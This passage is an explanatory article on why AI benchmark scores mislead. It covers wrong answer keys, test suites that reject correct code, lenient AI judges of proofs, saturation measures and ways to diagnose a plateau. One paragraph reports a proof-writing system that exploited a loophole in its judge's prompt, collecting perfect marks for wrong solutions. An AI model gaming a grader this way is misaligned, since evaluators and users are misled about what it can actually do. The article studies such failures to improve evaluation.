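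The company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. The experts reviewed 56 of the challenges and worked out their own reference answers because the official ones were secret. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question. Even if it had failed the other 14 in the earlier test, its score on these 56 would have been only 40% in that test. The rest of the gap must come from the judge, the reference answers or differences in how the model was run.

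The corrected scores still cover only questions with a definite answer. Ansari and colleagues also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them.

### Automated tests that reject working code

Automated tests can make the same kind of error when they grade code. SWE-bench Verified uses them to check models' solutions to 500 programming tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

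That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%. As in the physics audit, the audited tasks were chosen because models failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified as an example of how an evaluation can cause a plateau before models reach the limit of their abilities.

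### Lenient judges

A judge that accepts flawed work hides a model's real limits. This is especially likely with mathematical proofs, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through a false step. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges on 1,000 AI-written proofs that people marked from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. The last two columns apply the judge-error equation to models that write good proofs for 10% and 40% of problems.

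| AI judge | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Observed score at 10% | Observed score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judge with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 38% | 57% |
| Stricter judge without one | 17.2% | 26.1% | 23% | 40% |

Under the standard judge, a model that couldn't prove anything would score about 32%. Lenience also compresses the scores, so a true gain of 30 points appears as 19. The stricter judge scores the 40% model almost exactly right, but only because the wrong proofs it accepts offset the correct proofs it rejects at that level.

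Lenience can also make models appear to improve. Suppose a series of models stays at 60% true accuracy while its wrong answers become more convincing. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.97 and its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the observed score rises from 60% to 70%.

Something similar can happen when a model revises its work to satisfy a judge. Dang and colleagues describe a system in which one AI model writes a proof and revises it over many rounds in response to another model's criticism. They cite an earlier finding that on 28 of 30 problems, the system's own judge gave a perfect mark five times in a row, mostly to solutions that were completely wrong. They trace this to a loophole in the judge's prompt. When they ran the system once, they found only one such case, so the rate is uncertain. But developers who repeatedly tune a model against a benchmark's judge could run into the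 same problem.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) tested four AI judges on 224 maths answers by high-school students. The judges' marks differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26% to 49% of answers. In a check of 50 answers, a second human marker was never that far off. The researchers examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors and attributed 20 to lenience about gaps in the reasoning. They attributed another 26 to misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving credit the student hadn't earned.

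The same judges' marks on AI-written solutions are more relevant to ranking AI models. Large errors were less common in those marks but still frequent, at 13% to 43%.

### Saturation, stagnation and a true plateau

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum possible. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the maximum. Neither term implies a particular cause. Stagnation might come from a limit that all the models share, a noisy evaluation or a flaw in the benchmark.

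Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, so the benchmark has no unsolved problems left to separate them. In a true plateau, valid problems remain unsolved and successive models keep failing them at the same rate.

To measure how far the top scores have converged, Akhtar and colleagues use

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

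The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation.

That count depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 items and the first- and fifth-ranked models score 76% and 74%. Their method treats it as having 50 items and gives an index of 0.95. With the usual standard error, the index is 0.07. Switching to the usual formula kept only 18% of the 60 benchmarks in the same one of five saturation categories, although it largely preserved the order of the benchmarks.

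The index also can't detect judge error. It uses the best observed score as the benchmark's ceiling, so if the judge's errors keep every strong model's score near 76%, the benchmark looks saturated.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by testing the judge before adding new problems.

| Test | Judge error | Exhausted benchmark | True plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
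| Re-grade a random sample of answers | Verdicts are often wrong, especially for newer models | Nearly all valid problems have right answers | Rejected answers are mostly wrong |
| Change the judge | Scores or gaps often change | Little change | Little change |
| Add harder problems with reliable judging | Newer models do better | Newer models do better | Newer models do no better |

Re-grading should cover accepted and rejected answers from both older and newer models, and the people doing it shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepted a share q of a model's answers, its true accuracy is roughly

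q × (share of accepted answers that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of rejected answers that are right).

In the invented series of four models, the share of rejected answers that are actually right rises from 4% for model 1 to 18% for model 2, 43% for model 3 and 68% for model 4. Re-grading just 50 rejected answers from each model would make this rise obvious. Re-grading 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers from model 4 would put its accuracy at 92%, give or take about 3 points, instead of the observed 75.6%. The reviewers also need to check the questions and reference answers, since even a perfect judge will reject right answers if the answer key is wrong.

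Re-grading with a different judge is cheaper than re-grading by people and can cover every answer, but it can't replace human re-grading because both judges may make the same mistakes.

The evaluator should then plot the judge's sensitivity and specificity against difficulty, separately for each model. On Omni-MATH, a single average would have hidden that Omni-Judge lowered Gemini's score on the hardest problems and raised Kimi's. The difficulty ratings must not come from the judge's verdicts, because otherwise a problem will look hard just because the judge rejects correct answers to it.

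Harder problems are most useful once the evaluator knows that the judge can grade them accurately. The old judge may be even less accurate on them, so they should be hard to solve but easy to check. If newer models do better than older ones on these problems, either the old benchmark was saturated or its judge made errors, and the re-grading should show which. If they do no better, a true plateau becomes more likely, at least for that kind of problem.

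### Comparing right answers after saturation

Writing harder problems takes time, and two models may solve the same problem correctly in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could use those differences to predict how well models would do on harder problems.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. They counted a problem as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. The judge compared only correct solutions to saturated problems, including the models' reasoning and use of tools. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert the judge's verdicts into predictions of 16 newer models' ability in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. They compared these predictions with the newer models' measured ability on the unsaturated problems.

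Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but the reduction is smaller after taking square roots, with the typical error falling from about 1.2 to 0.5. Scoring each solution separately worked much less well, with a squared error of 1.01. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a harder test.

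Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four subjects, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. It was less dependable in earlier periods, when it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten maths and science tests. It also underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models, released in early 2025, by 2 to 3 units. Hiding these models' reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but the error was still far higher than for other models from the same period. An evaluator relying on this method then could have mistaken a large improvement for a small one.
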